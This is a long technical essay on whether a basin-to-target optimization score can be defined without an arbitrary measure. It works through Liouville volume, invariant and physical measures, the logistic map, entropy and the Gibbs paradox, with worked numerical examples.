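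Each variable added to a system's description narrows the set of compatible microscopic states. If every position and momentum were included, only one microscopic state would be left. A single state has zero volume in classical mechanics, so log W would have no finite value. This counts against the reply, which Jaynes considers, that each experiment uses only some of the variables and the true entropy depends on all of them.

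In *The Many Faces of Entropy*, Grad (1961) likewise assigned entropy to a chosen mathematical description of a system rather than to the system itself. A more detailed description can express more order, so it should have a smaller entropy. For two descriptions to be comparable, Grad also required the entropy of a coarse state to equal the highest entropy of any finer state compatible with it. This condition relates the descriptions but does not single out any of them as correct.

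Jaynes's two experiments pick out different sets of microscopic states, but he measures both sets by the same volume, so his argument doesn't support the view that measures are arbitrary. His comparison resembles scoring one system's optimization for two different targets. The software update, by contrast, left the charging area where it was and changed its measured size relative to the rest of the room.

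Jaynes did object to one practice that resembles the software update. The entropy that Gibbs calculated from the exact probability distribution never changes for an isolated system, but the entropy of a real gas rises as it expands into a vacuum. Many physicists obtain an increase by coarse-graining, which means dividing the space of microscopic states into cells and averaging the distribution within each cell. Jaynes replied that this increase comes only from the averaging and has no physical significance. The difference between the averaged and exact entropies reflects how someone chose the cells. McGlynn agrees that the procedure is arbitrary in classical mechanics, and notes that textbooks still use it.

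An entropy can still be informative once the variables are fixed. According to Jaynes, W then has an objective side, because it measures how much control an experimenter has over the microscopic state when they can adjust only those variables. Experimenters who use the same variables can measure the same changes in entropy, so even those who disagree about which variables matter can check each other's results.

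The score can depend on which states one merges, as identical particles show. Suppose two marbles can each start in either of two trays, and a machine tips both into the left tray. If the marbles have different colours, there are four possible arrangements, and the machine scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If they look alike, the two arrangements with one marble in each tray merge. This leaves three arrangements, and counting each one equally gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The inheritance rule would give the merged arrangement a weight of two, which would restore the score of 2 bits.

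A finer description of the trays has nearly the same effect. If each tray has 1,000 slots that hold one marble each, every arrangement of two identical marbles corresponds to two arrangements of coloured ones. The factor of two cancels, so both counts give 2.0007 bits. Disputes over how to count such states are part of the Gibbs paradox, a group of puzzles about the entropy of mixtures. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, credit several authors with the insight that the paradox disappears once one accepts that a system has many entropies.

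Some choices matter less as a system grows. The set of "reasonably probable" microscopic states has no sharp boundary, and one could include enough states to cover 50% of the probability or 99%. Jaynes cites a theorem, first noted by Claude Shannon, that log W per particle tends to the same value either way, where W is the number of states included. For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. For a million tosses, the smallest set of sequences with a 99% probability is about 2²²⁰⁰ times as large as the smallest set with a 50% probability. In bits, however, the two sizes are about 471,000 and 469,000, which differ by less than half a percent.

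The effect of changing the measure does not always shrink in this way. For any number of balls rolling slowly down separate valleys, the combined score by height is twice the combined score by distance.

### Counting stable states

Perhaps the system's own motion could determine which states to count. Grains in a crowded box can settle into many stable packings. If they always slide towards lower energy, almost every starting arrangement leads to one particular packing. The space of arrangements therefore divides into basins, one for each packing, apart from a few arrangements on the borders between them. Changing coordinates relabels the arrangements but does not change which packing each leads to, so the number of basins stays the same.

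Counting these basins and measuring their volumes can still give different answers. Suppose a box has only four packings, whose basins take up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the state space's volume. A device shakes the box until the grains are in the basin of one chosen packing, then stops. That basin is its target, and its own basin is the whole space. The device scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, by counting, whichever packing is chosen, but its score by volume is 0.51 bits if the chosen packing has the 70% basin and 3.32 bits if it has a 10% basin.

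The count of four also comes from the grains without the device. With the device running, the grains can come to rest only in the chosen packing. The device's basin and its target then each contain one resting place, which gives zero bits. The ball in the valley also has only one resting place, so counting resting places fails the plain-case test.

In *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) describe two entropies, one based on the number of basins and the other on their volumes. The first is the logarithm of the number of basins. The second is Shannon's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of ending in packing i, which they obtain from the volume of its basin. In the box with four packings, the first is 2 bits and the second is 1.36 bits. The two are equal only if all the basins have the same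 volume.

Real systems have far too many basins to list, so Casiulis and Martiniani turn the count into a measurement of volume. The basins fill the accessible space without gaps, so

number of basins = total volume / average basin volume.

Measuring a sample of basins is enough, but random starting points bias the sample because they land in large basins more often. In the box with four packings, the true average volume is 25% of the total. The average over random starts is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10%, or 52%, and dividing the total volume by that average would give fewer than two packings. Averaging the reciprocals of the volumes corrects the bias, since 0.7/0.7 + 0.3/0.1 = 4.

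Measuring the volume of even one basin is hard in high dimensions, because most of it can lie in long, thin spikes. Casiulis and Martiniani show this with a 64-dimensional cube whose volume is known. They scatter 100,000 random points in balls of various sizes around the cube's centre and count how many fall inside the cube. Small balls miss the corners, and almost no points from large balls land in the cube. Even their best estimate is off by roughly 50%.

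Their alternative starts from the stable state at the bottom of a basin. A simulated particle moves at random inside the basin, attached to the bottom by a spring. When the spring is very stiff, the particle never reaches the basin's edge, and a standard formula gives the effective volume it explores. The researchers then simulate weaker and weaker springs to calculate how this volume grows. With no spring, it equals the volume of the basin.

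This method measures volume in the space of the grains' positions. A basin's share of that volume equals the probability of its packing only if the starting arrangements are spread evenly over the space. Pouring the grains in from one corner gives a different starting distribution, which may produce the same packings in different proportions.

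## Liouville volume: the measure used in physics

Physicists usually describe a mechanical system by the positions and momenta of all its parts, and they measure a set of states by its volume in those coordinates, called the *Liouville volume*. On physical grounds it is the best candidate for the natural measure, because motion without friction never changes the volume of any set of states. This also makes it a poor basis for the score, since such motion cannot carry a large basin into a small target.

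### Hamiltonian motion and Liouville's theorem

Take a weight that slides on a frictionless rail at the end of a spring. Its position q is its distance from the resting point, negative on one side, and its momentum p is its mass m times its velocity. The pair (q, p) is the weight's state, so the state space is a plane. With s for the stiffness of the spring, the energy is

H(q, p) = p²/2m + sq²/2,

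and the motion follows from the energy through Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the weight, the first equation gives the velocity, p/m, and the second gives the pull of the spring, −sq. A system is *Hamiltonian* if it obeys equations of this form, with one pair for each position coordinate.

Now let every state in a small patch of the plane move for a while. The patch grows or shrinks at a rate given by the divergence of the flow, which adds up how fast neighbouring states separate in each direction:

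∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0.

The two terms cancel for every smooth H because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The forum post *Liouville's theorem and the second law* does the same calculation with a tiny rectangle of states. In a short time dt, its width is multiplied by 1 + (∂²H/∂p∂q)dt and its height by 1 − (∂²H/∂p∂q)dt, so its area stays the same to first order in dt. Larger patches also keep their area, even if they stretch into long, thin threads. With more position coordinates, the terms cancel pair by pair, so the volume in all the positions and momenta is conserved, which is Liouville's theorem. The theorem also holds if H changes with time, since the terms cancel at every moment.

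### The same volume in all canonical coordinates

The ball in the valley scored 6.64 bits by its distance x from the bottom and 13.29 bits by its height y = x². Momentum removes this kind of disagreement. If we describe a frictionless ball by y instead of x, Hamilton's equations still hold, provided that we also replace the momentum p by p/(2x). Near any given place, the new position coordinate stretches lengths by 2x and the new momentum coordinate shrinks them by 2x, so areas come out the same. (At x = 0 the change of coordinates breaks down, but a single line has no area.)

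Coordinates in which Hamilton's equations hold are called *canonical*, and a canonical change may also mix positions with momenta. Let Q and P be functions of q and p. The chain rule gives

dQ/dt = (∂H/∂P) · (∂Q/∂q · ∂P/∂p − ∂Q/∂p · ∂P/∂q).

Hamilton's equations require dQ/dt to equal ∂H/∂P. For this to hold for every H, the second bracket must be 1. This bracket is the factor by which the change of coordinates multiplies areas. With more than one pair of coordinates, the corresponding factor for volumes is also 1.

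Moser's theorem shows that suitable coordinates can produce nearly any density, but restricting the choice to canonical coordinates removes that freedom. Canonical changes of coordinates can carry any state to any other, so a density that has the same form in all canonical coordinates must be constant, and a constant factor cancels from the score.

Liouville volume settles the earlier choice between amplitude and energy in favor of energy. The states of the weight with energy up to E fill an ellipse of area E/f, where f is the number of oscillations per second, so area is proportional to energy. Reducing the amplitude to a hundredth reduces the energy to a ten-thousandth, which counts as 13.29 bits.

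### Why the score is zero

A reversible rule on a finite list of states cannot map 100 states into a set of 10, because some of them would land on the same state and the rule could not be run backwards. The argument for volumes is similar but needs a little more care.

Let μ be a measure that the motion preserves, meaning that for every region A, the set of states that will be in A one step later has the same measure as A. Suppose the system never leaves the target T after entering it. Let Bₙ be the set of states that reach T within n steps.

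1. A state in Bₙ may arrive early, but it then stays in T. So Bₙ is exactly the set of states that will be in T after n steps.
2. The motion preserves μ at each of those steps, so μ(Bₙ) = μ(T) for every n.
3. The sets B₀, B₁, B₂, … each contain the one before, and together they make up the basin B. The measure of such a growing sequence approaches the measure of the whole, so μ(B) = μ(T).

If μ(T) is finite and positive, the score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The set of states outside the target that ever reach it has zero volume. The proof relies only on the motion preserving Liouville volume, so it applies to every other invariant measure.

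The proof requires finite volumes. Suppose beads with momenta between 1 and 2 drift to the right on an endless frictionless wire, and the target is everything to the right of a mark on the wire. Every bead reaches the target and stays there. But the target, the basin and the part of the basin outside the target all have infinite area, so the ratio is undefined. This exception applies to systems that fly apart, not to builders in a sealed chamber.

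A target of zero volume can't have a basin of positive volume either. For example, a frictionless pendulum given exactly the right push approaches its upright position forever without reaching it. The target is a single point and the basin is a curve, so both have zero area. The basin can't be larger because the proof also applies to the set of states that stay within some small distance of the upright point forever. The basin can have no more area than this set, and the set's area goes to zero as the distance does.

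### Flint's closed systems

The optimizing systems in Flint's definition are closed, like the sealed chamber with the builders and their supplies. If such a system is Hamiltonian, has finite volume and never leaves its target, it scores 0 bits. So under Liouville volume, none of Flint's examples optimizes, including the tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side.

The forum user clwainwright reached this conclusion from the second law of thermodynamics in a comment under Flint's essay (also in *All of clwainwright's Comments + Replies*). Entropy increases, so in a closed system the target can never be smaller than the basin. For example, a seed with its soil and sunlight has far fewer possible configurations than a tree with the heat it has given off. Because someone might want to leave out the sunlight and heat, clwainwright also gives the example of a mushroom that grows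 from spores in a closed box of dirt and air. Thomas Kwa replied that he agreed about closed systems.

*The ground of optimization* anticipates the related worry that any sealed chamber eventually decays into a uniform gas. Flint concedes that, in this sense, there are no optimizing systems at all, but he does not take this very seriously, because physicists and engineers constantly study steady states that will not last forever. That is a good answer to the worry about decay, but not to the objection from volume, which applies just as much while the tree is still growing.

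One of Flint's two refinements requires only that the system tends towards its target up to some finite time. But if all the starting states have to be in the target at that time, the target must have at least as much volume as they do. The blog post *Jaynes on Entropy* gives this as a general requirement for any device that reliably turns states of one description into states of another, and derives the second law from it.

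Perhaps the starting states need not all be in the target at the same moment. Suppose that each of them spends at least a fraction f of the available time there. At any one moment, the starting states that are currently in the target have at most the target's volume. Averaging over the whole period gives f · μ(B) ≤ μ(T), so

score ≤ log₂(1/f).

If a crew takes one year to build a house that stands for the other 99 years of a century, f is 0.99 and the score is at most 0.0145 bits. A high score is possible only for systems that are rarely in their targets, such as a frictionless ball that passes quickly through the bottom of its valley.

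Flint's other refinement, which Kwa preferred, is to assume an external power source. A power source alone is not enough, because an outside force that pushes parts of the system on a fixed schedule only makes H depend on time, and Liouville's theorem still holds in that case. Something also has to carry entropy away, as the tree's surroundings do when they absorb its heat, so the refinement works only if we stop treating the system as closed.

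### Counting only the variables one cares about

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example of optimization that is compatible with the second law. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows whether it is at 0 or 1. Someone forces it to 1. The second law then requires one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. Nobody cares about the photon, so entropy has gone down relative to people's preferences.

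A reversible rule for the switch and the photon shows where the bit goes:

| Switch before | Photon before | Switch after | Photon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | 1 | absent |
| 1 | absent | 1 | present |
| 0 | present | 0 | absent |
| 1 | present | 0 | present |

If there is no photon at the start, the switch ends at 1 whatever its initial position. The two possible joint states of switch and photon map to two joint states, which is 0 bits of optimization, while the switch's two positions map to one, which is 1 bit. If a photon is already there, the switch ends at 0 and the world is lost, so the device succeeds only because its surroundings start out empty.

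Liouville volume can weight the switch's two positions by the volume of the microscopic states corresponding to each, so the weights depend on the mechanism rather than on anyone's preference. If the two volumes are equal, forcing the switch to 1 scores 1 bit. If the mechanism has three times as much volume at 1 as at 0, the score is 0.42 bits. If it has three times as much at 0 as at 1, the score is 2 bits.

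Someone still has to choose the list of variables. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes that if people's preferences did not separate the variables they care about from everything else, the second law would prohibit optimization altogether. This dependence is a small problem for him because his score included a preference ordering from the start. It is a bigger problem for Flint, because a tree has no preferences from which we could infer that its height matters and the motion of the air around it does not.

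*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* also treats optimization as a loss of entropy in part of the world. For example, building materials that could have been lying anywhere end up as the planned house, and many positions in the middle of a chess game lead to a trapped king. This account starts from uncertainty about the subsystem's configuration, so it requires specifying how likely each initial configuration was, as well as the subsystem's boundary.

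### Letting friction in

Friction makes a subsystem's volume shrink without any reference to preferences. Put the weight on the spring in air, so that drag reduces its momentum at a rate γ:

dq/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −sq − γp.

The divergence is now −γ, and every patch of states shrinks in area by the factor e^(−γt). With γ = 0.1 per second, the factor after a minute is e^(−6), or about 1/403. If the basin is all states below the energy at which the spring would break, and the target is the region those states occupy after a minute, the score is 6/ln 2, or 8.66 bits. The weight stays in the target afterwards. Liouville volume therefore passes the plain-case test for a system with friction, although it failed the test for closed systems.

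The weight and the air molecules together form a Hamiltonian system, whose volume of states has not changed, so the air's states must have spread out as the weight's states drew together. The score is 8.66 bits if the boundary encloses only the weight, but the argument for closed systems applies again if it also encloses the air. An engineer has good reasons to draw the boundary around the weight alone, but those reasons concern what the engineer wants to predict or control.

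The equations of the damped weight, taken alone, do not even determine the area. Define a new momentum P = pe^(γt). Then q and P obey Hamilton's equations with the time-dependent energy function

e^(−γt)P²/2m + e^(γt)sq²/2,

which physicists know as the Caldirola–Kanai Hamiltonian. Area in q and P never changes, so the same motion scores 0 bits. One can fairly object that P is an artificial quantity. After a minute, one unit of P corresponds to only 1/403 of a unit of ordinary momentum, so the measuring rod has changed along with the thing measured. The ordinary momentum p is also the one that appears in the Hamiltonian of the weight and the air together. I think this is a sound objection for the weight, though it relies on the air that we had just left out.

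### The cost in heat

When a subsystem's volume shrinks, its surroundings have to take up the difference, and this sets a minimum on the heat they receive. If the subsystem's states start evenly spread over a region and end in one 2ⁿ times smaller, the surroundings' volume must grow at least 2ⁿ-fold. Their entropy then rises by at least n · k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Heat equals temperature times the change in entropy for surroundings at a steady temperature, so

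heat released ≥ n · k · temperature · ln 2.

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this bound in 1961 for the erasure of computer memory. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Liouville volume has an advantage over the other measures because the bound sets the same minimum heat release for every halving of a subsystem's volume at a given temperature, whereas a bit measured by vertical extent has no fixed minimum. But the heat a system actually gives off is a poor indicator of its score, because it can far exceed the minimum. The damped weight's 8.66 bits require the release of at least 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and a weight that starts with one joule of energy releases nearly all of it within the minute, about 4 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum. The bound also assumes the same boundary between subsystem and surroundings as the score.

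### Infinite volumes and energy shells

Momentum has no upper limit, so even one particle in a box has infinite Liouville volume unless its energy is limited. Limiting the energy makes the volume finite for an ordinary gas in a box, but not for point particles that attract one another by Newtonian gravity, as Schiffrin and Wald (2012) point out in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*. These particles can get arbitrarily close together and release unlimited kinetic energy. Some groups bind ever more tightly while the whole system gets hotter, and it never reaches equilibrium. Liouville volume alone therefore does not justify Flint's remark that nearly all configurations of the universe are close to a uniform gas.

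When the total volume is infinite, the share that a region takes up can depend on the order in which one counts. Schiffrin and Wald give the example that even numbers make up half of the list 1, 2, 3, 4, … but a third of the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, although both lists contain every positive integer once.

Cosmologists ran into the same problem when they asked what share of possible universes undergo inflation, a brief period of extremely rapid early expansion. In a simple model, each universe is the same everywhere and contains a single field. At a given expansion rate, its state consists of its size and the value of the field. Size has no upper limit, so the total volume of possible states is infinite. Since whether inflation happens depends only on the field, it seems harmless to calculate the share among universes below some maximum size and then let that maximum grow.

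The result depends strongly on when one imposes the maximum size. Schiffrin and Wald calculated the share of universes that inflate by a factor of at least e⁶⁰. When they imposed the maximum early, the share was 0.99996, in agreement with Carroll and Tam. When they imposed it at the end of inflation, the share was about 10⁻⁸⁰, in agreement with Gibbons and Turok. Both calculations use the same conserved measure. The second share is so small because a universe that inflates by e⁶⁰ and is still below the maximum must have started out extremely small, and few universes do. On Yudkowsky's formula, inflation as an outcome would score less than 0.0001 bits in the first case and about 266 bits in the second.

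Limiting the energy also involves a choice when we measure a subsystem. Suppose we measure each stretch of the ball's valley by the Liouville area of all states in which the ball is there. If we include the same range of momenta everywhere, we recover length along the slope as the measure, and the score is 6.64 bits. If we include only momenta too small to carry a frictionless ball over the rim, the range of momenta at x is proportional to √(1 − x²), and the score is 6.30 bits.

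A closed system has constant energy, so its states lie on a surface with zero volume. Physicists measure a region of this surface by taking the volume of a thin shell around the region and dividing it by the difference in energy between the shell's two sides. The motion preserves this measure too, so the score is still zero.

Schiffrin and Wald also question whether Liouville volume can be treated as probability. In their view, this is justified for a gas because the gas has had time to explore its energy surface and lose all trace of its initial state, and ignorance alone could not justify it. A growing tree is far from such an equilibrium, and its next state depends heavily on its present one. Its Liouville volume is still well defined, but nothing in the physics makes that volume the probability of finding a tree.

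### Systems without a Hamiltonian description

The robot vacuum cleaner's map of squares and the square-root program's numerical state have no momenta, but one can add them artificially. For example, the law of the ball in syrup, dx/dt = −x, follows from the energy function H = −xp, which also gives dp/dt = p. As the distance x shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value, the added momentum p grows a hundredfold, so areas in the (x, p) plane stay constant. The same method works for any smooth law of motion, so it cannot be used to determine which measure suits x.

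The computer that runs the square-root program is a physical object with positions and momenta. If each memory cell has the same volume when it stores a 0 as when it stores a 1, then every stored pattern of 64 cells has the same volume, and measuring Liouville volume is equivalent to counting floating-point numbers. The score is then about 63 bits again, and it still depends on the number format the engineers chose.

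### Counting quantum states

Quantum mechanics gives Liouville volume an absolute unit. A region with n pairs of positions and momenta contains roughly its volume divided by hⁿ distinguishable states, where h is Planck's constant. The unit cancels from the score for large regions, but it limits how small a target can be, because no target can contain less than one state. A damped weight that oscillates once per second and starts with up to one joule has about 1.5 × 10³³ states available. If it could lose all the energy that quantum mechanics allows, it would score about 110 bits, whereas the classical score for a single resting point is infinite.

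Closed quantum systems have the same problem as classical ones. Their motion is *unitary*, which means that perfectly distinguishable states stay perfectly distinguishable. If a target has room for ten mutually distinguishable states, the basin has room for at most ten, because all its states end up in the target. The basin also contains the target, so it has room for exactly ten, and the score is 0 bits. A subsystem can still lose states to its surroundings, but the count then depends on where someone draws the boundary, as it did for the weight and the air.

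## Measures produced by a system's long-run behaviour

Liouville volume applies to systems with positions and momenta, but a system's own motion can define a measure even without them. A region's size is the share of time a trajectory spends there over a very long run. Adding the shares of separate regions gives the size of the regions combined, and calculating the shares doesn't require a choice of coordinates.

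### Ergodic and physical measures

If the share of time the system spends in each region converges, the limiting shares form an invariant measure, because starting the record one step later changes only its first and last entries. An invariant probability measure is *ergodic* if the state space can't be split into two parts of positive weight that the system never crosses between. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, almost every trajectory then spends a long-run share of its time in each region equal to the region's weight. But "almost every" is defined by the ergodic measure itself, so if all the weight is on one fixed point, the theorem covers only a system that starts exactly there.

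Young's *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?* gives a stricter condition. A measure is *physical* if it gives the correct long-run averages of continuous quantities for a set of starting states with positive ordinary volume. The point mass at the bottom of the valley is physical for the ball in the syrup, even though the ball only approaches the bottom, because the quantities being averaged are continuous.

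SRB measures are named after Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen, who introduced them in the 1970s for chaotic systems with friction. Such systems stretch sets of states in some directions and compress them in others, and they often settle onto a set of zero volume. An SRB measure lives on that set and has a density along the directions of stretching. Young calls SRB measures the invariant measures "most compatible with volume when volume is not preserved". An ergodic SRB measure is physical if the system stretches or compresses sets of states in every direction. The ball's point mass is physical but not SRB, because the ball's motion in the valley doesn't stretch sets of states in any direction.

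*SRB measures and Young towers for surface diffeomorphisms* (2019) points out that some systems have no physical measure. The frictionless weight on a spring is an example. The fraction of time it spends in each region of the state space depends on its amplitude, and the states with any one amplitude form a curve of zero area.

Invariant measures are much easier to find. Krylov and Bogolyubov proved in 1937 that every continuous map f of a compact space to itself has at least one invariant probability measure. (A closed interval is compact, while the whole number line is not.) The proof starts from any probability measure ν₀. Let νᵢ be the measure carried over by i steps of the motion, and average the first n of them:

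Aₙ = (ν₀ + ν₁ + … + νₙ₋₁) / n.

One more step of the motion removes ν₀ from the sum and adds νₙ, so each region's size changes by at most 1/n. Because the space is compact, some subsequence of these averages approaches a limit, and because f is continuous, that limit is invariant. On the real line, which is not compact, the map x → x + 1 pushes all the weight towards infinity and has no invariant probability measure.

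The theorem doesn't determine which invariant measure one gets, and there are usually many. The point mass at any resting point is invariant. So is the measure that divides the weight equally among the states of a repeating cycle, and so is any mixture of invariant measures.

### The logistic map

Let x be the size of an insect population, as a fraction of the largest size it can reach. In a crude model called the logistic map, the next generation has size 4x(1 − x), so small populations nearly quadruple and crowded ones crash. Suppose a pest controller can bring the population from any size down to 0.01 or less and hold it there. The basin is the interval from 0 to 1 and the target is the interval from 0 to 0.01, as for the ball, so the score by length is again 6.64 bits.

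Without the controller, the population fluctuates chaotically. From almost every starting size, its time shares approach the density

1 / (π√(x(1 − x))),

which is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle. The coordinate θ = (2/π) arcsin √x shows why this density is invariant. Since x = sin²(πθ/2), the next value of x is 4 sin²(πθ/2) cos²(πθ/2) = sin²(πθ). So θ doubles if it is at most 1/2, and otherwise becomes 2 − 2θ. Every interval of θ has two sets of predecessors, one in each half of the range, and each is half as long as the interval. Together they are as long as the interval itself, so length in θ is invariant. The long-run density is flat in θ, and dθ/dx converts it into the formula above.

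The target therefore has mass (2/π) arcsin 0.1, or 0.0638, and the controller scores log₂(1/0.0638), or 3.97 bits. This is 2.67 bits less than under the length measure, because the population would be that small in about one generation in sixteen even without the controller.

The other invariant measures give other scores. A population of exactly 0 stays at 0, and one of 3/4 stays at 3/4. A population can also alternate between about 0.345 and 0.905, and there are infinitely many longer cycles. The point mass at 0 gives the controller 0 bits, while the one at 3/4 gives an infinite score. A mixture with weight r at 0 and the rest at 3/4 gives log₂(1/r), so the invariant measures of this one map allow every positive score. Unlike the U-shaped measure, these measures are not physical. For example, a population at 0.750001 soon moves away from 3/4.

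### Many starting measures, one result

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold uses an imaginary machine, the "parabola gadget", to explain why some measures deserve to be called "natural". As Robertson and Franklin (2024) describe it in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, a ball starts on a diagonal line, moves vertically to a parabola, then horizontally back to the diagonal, and repeats. If the parabola is the graph of 4x(1 − x), each round trip is one step of the logistic map.

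In Myrvold's example, a machine moves a ball to a new position x at each step. An even distribution over x does not stay even, and different starting distributions become very close to the same U-shaped one after only five steps. In one of Myrvold's diagrams, zone B is twice as wide as zone A, but every ball in zone B at one step is in zone A at the next, so in the long run the ball is at least as likely to be in A as in B.

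The distribution of the insect population's size converges in the same way. If the initial population is equally likely to have any size, the probability that it is at most 0.01 is 1% at the start, 0.5% after one generation, 5.1% after two and 6.1% after three, and it converges to 6.38%. Because uncertainty about θ roughly doubles at each step, much narrower initial distributions also converge, though more slowly. According to Robertson and Franklin, if a hand places the ball with an uncertainty of a nanometre, 32 steps are enough to make zone A more likely than zone B.

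Myrvold (2021), in *What Could a 'Natural Measure' Be?*, concludes that the U-shaped measure is natural for systems that have run freely long enough for the initial disagreements to disappear. He adds that this kind of standard can't be used to judge how probable the early universe's conditions were. This limitation matters for the basin-to-target score because the score measures a set of *starting* states. If insects have lived in a field for many generations before the pest controller arrives, the U-shaped measure describes the population the controller finds well. If a ship has just brought in a few insects and every population size up to 0.02 is equally likely, the controller's score is 1 bit.

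Myrvold's argument builds on the older *method of arbitrary functions*, which de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, traces to von Kries in 1886 and Poincaré in 1896. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, follows a version by Eberhard Hopf from 1934. A wheel with equal red and black sections, whose initial speed determines where it stops, illustrates the method. A slightly faster spin ends on the next section, so the range of speeds divides into narrow bands that lead alternately to red and black, with neighbouring bands about equally wide. If the probability density of speeds hardly changes from one band to the next, red has a probability close to one half, whatever the density's overall shape. For bands of equal width, even if the density varies by up to 10% within each pair of bands, the probability of red stays between 47.6% and 52.4%. If optimization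 is measured by the probabilities of the outcomes, a hidden magnet that always stops the wheel on red would therefore score about 1 bit, and people with very different expectations about how fast the croupier spins the wheel would agree on that score.

This agreement holds only for sufficiently simple regions. The logistic map is not reversible, because two populations can have the same successor. Myrvold makes his gadget reversible by adding a pointer z between 0 and 1 that stores which side the ball came from. If the ball was on the left, z becomes z/2, and if it was on the right, z becomes 1 − z/2. If the ball is known to start on the left, z lies in the lowest or highest quarter of its range after two steps, and in one of three separate strips after three. The strips keep getting thinner and more numerous with further steps.

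The strips always cover half of the range in total. They have probability 1 under the evolved distribution but 1/2 under the limiting one, so if we used the limiting distribution to score a target made up of exactly these strips, the score would be off by one bit however long we waited. *Remark on the (Non)convergence of Ensemble Densities in Dynamical Systems* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and Sinai, 1998) examines this failure of densities to converge in reversible systems. The probabilities of ordinary intervals can still converge.

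### Which starting measures are smooth?

Both arguments exclude some starting distributions. Robertson and Franklin call the acceptable ones "not too wiggly". A distribution that puts all its weight on x = 3/4 never becomes U-shaped, and a croupier who could hit only the speeds that produce red would get red every time.

The exclusion is mild for the long-run result. Any starting distribution with a density relative to length in x or in x² leads to the same U-shaped measure. The definition of a physical measure uses volume only to distinguish sets of positive size from sets of size zero. The same sets have size zero whether size is measured by distance or by height, although nearly all other sets change size. Physical measures therefore remain physical under the changes of coordinates that made the ball's score vary from 6.64 to 13.29 bits.

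They don't survive every continuous relabelling. Pick a number p between 0 and 1. There is a way to relabel the population sizes, continuous in both directions and with their order unchanged, after which the logistic map becomes

y → y/p for y up to p, and y → (1 − y)/(1 − p) for larger y.

This law is as simple as the original one, and it preserves length in y. If we call a distribution smooth when it has a density in y, then smooth distributions converge to the uniform distribution over y. When p = 1/2, y is the coordinate θ from above, but other values of p give a different measure and change the score.

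| Position of the peak, p | Share of the target | Controller's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 9.28 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0638 | 3.97 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.417 | 1.26 bits |

The insects and the controller are the same in all three rows. For p = 0.2 or 0.8, y is a very rough function of x. It climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every x. But x is an equally rough function of y, and the rule for the next generation doesn't determine which of the two to call smooth. A biologist would sensibly reject y because, unlike x, it isn't proportional to a number of insects.

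Mathematicians make this assumption openly. The definition of a physical measure in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) begins by fixing a reference measure, and *SRB measures for C∞ surface diffeomorphisms* (2021) takes ordinary volume as the natural one. Strevens notes that the wheel's regular pattern also depends on how one measures the initial speed. On a speed scale that made every red band twice as wide as the black ones, an even distribution would give red a probability of two thirds. Ismael (2009) argues more generally in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* that dynamical laws alone do not yield a probability distribution, because one has to start with a distribution and evolve it forward.

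Philosophers disagree about how objective the resulting probabilities are. Hoefer (2024), in *Beyond Chance and Credence*, a review of Myrvold's book of the same name, says they are as objective as the dynamics of the system, though he doubts that the account covers card shuffling or car accidents. De Canson had already argued, against Myrvold and others, that the method is a theorem about grouping fine-grained states into coarse ones. It would work equally well for numbered balls in an urn, where nothing moves. On her view, the dynamics cannot make the probabilities objective, and a result that is insensitive to the input is no more objective than one that is sensitive to it.

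Even if de Canson is right about the word, insensitivity would be valuable for the score, which is meant to be a number everyone can agree on. But only people who already share a notion of smoothness would agree on it. People do share such a notion for most physical quantities, and this is a much weaker requirement than sharing a measure, but it still does not meet the no-choice test.

### The controlled system's own measure

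So far the measure has come from the insects without their controller. If we instead use the long-run behaviour of the system with its controller, the population spends almost all its time in the target, so the target has almost all the weight and the score is about 0 bits. The ball in the syrup also scores 0 bits under its point mass at the bottom, so physical measures fail the plain-case test.

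Like Liouville volume, every other invariant measure of the complete system gives no weight to the part of the basin outside the target, so switching to one doesn't help. The system visits the starting states that made the process look like optimization once and never returns, so they have no share of its long-run time. If the measure also gives the target no weight, as can happen when a system has several separate targets, the score is undefined.

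### Removing the controller

One way to avoid this problem is to take the measure from the uncontrolled system and the basin and target from the controlled one, as in the calculation that gave 3.97 bits for the pest controller. This requires specifying which part of the system is the controller, a division that Flint's definition deliberately avoids. Imagining the optimizer removed also raises other difficulties.

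For the score to be finite, the uncontrolled system must also have a physical measure that gives the target some weight. Suppose the insects' growth factor is 3.83 instead of 4, a reduction of about 4%. Almost every population then settles into a cycle of about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. The target has zero weight, so the same controller's score rises from 3.97 bits to infinity.

The ball in the syrup has no obvious controller. If we treat the slope as one and replace it with level ground, the ball stays wherever someone puts it. Each place then has its own point mass, none of these is physical, and nothing in the dynamics justifies weighting the places by distance or anything else.

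Even with a suitable measure, the result describes the starting states only if the uncontrolled system ran for long enough before the controller took over. This condition holds for a pest that has lived in a field for years. For Flint's builders and their sealed chamber, it would hold only if the timber and tools were left alone until their arrangement no longer depended on how they were delivered.

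### Adding noise

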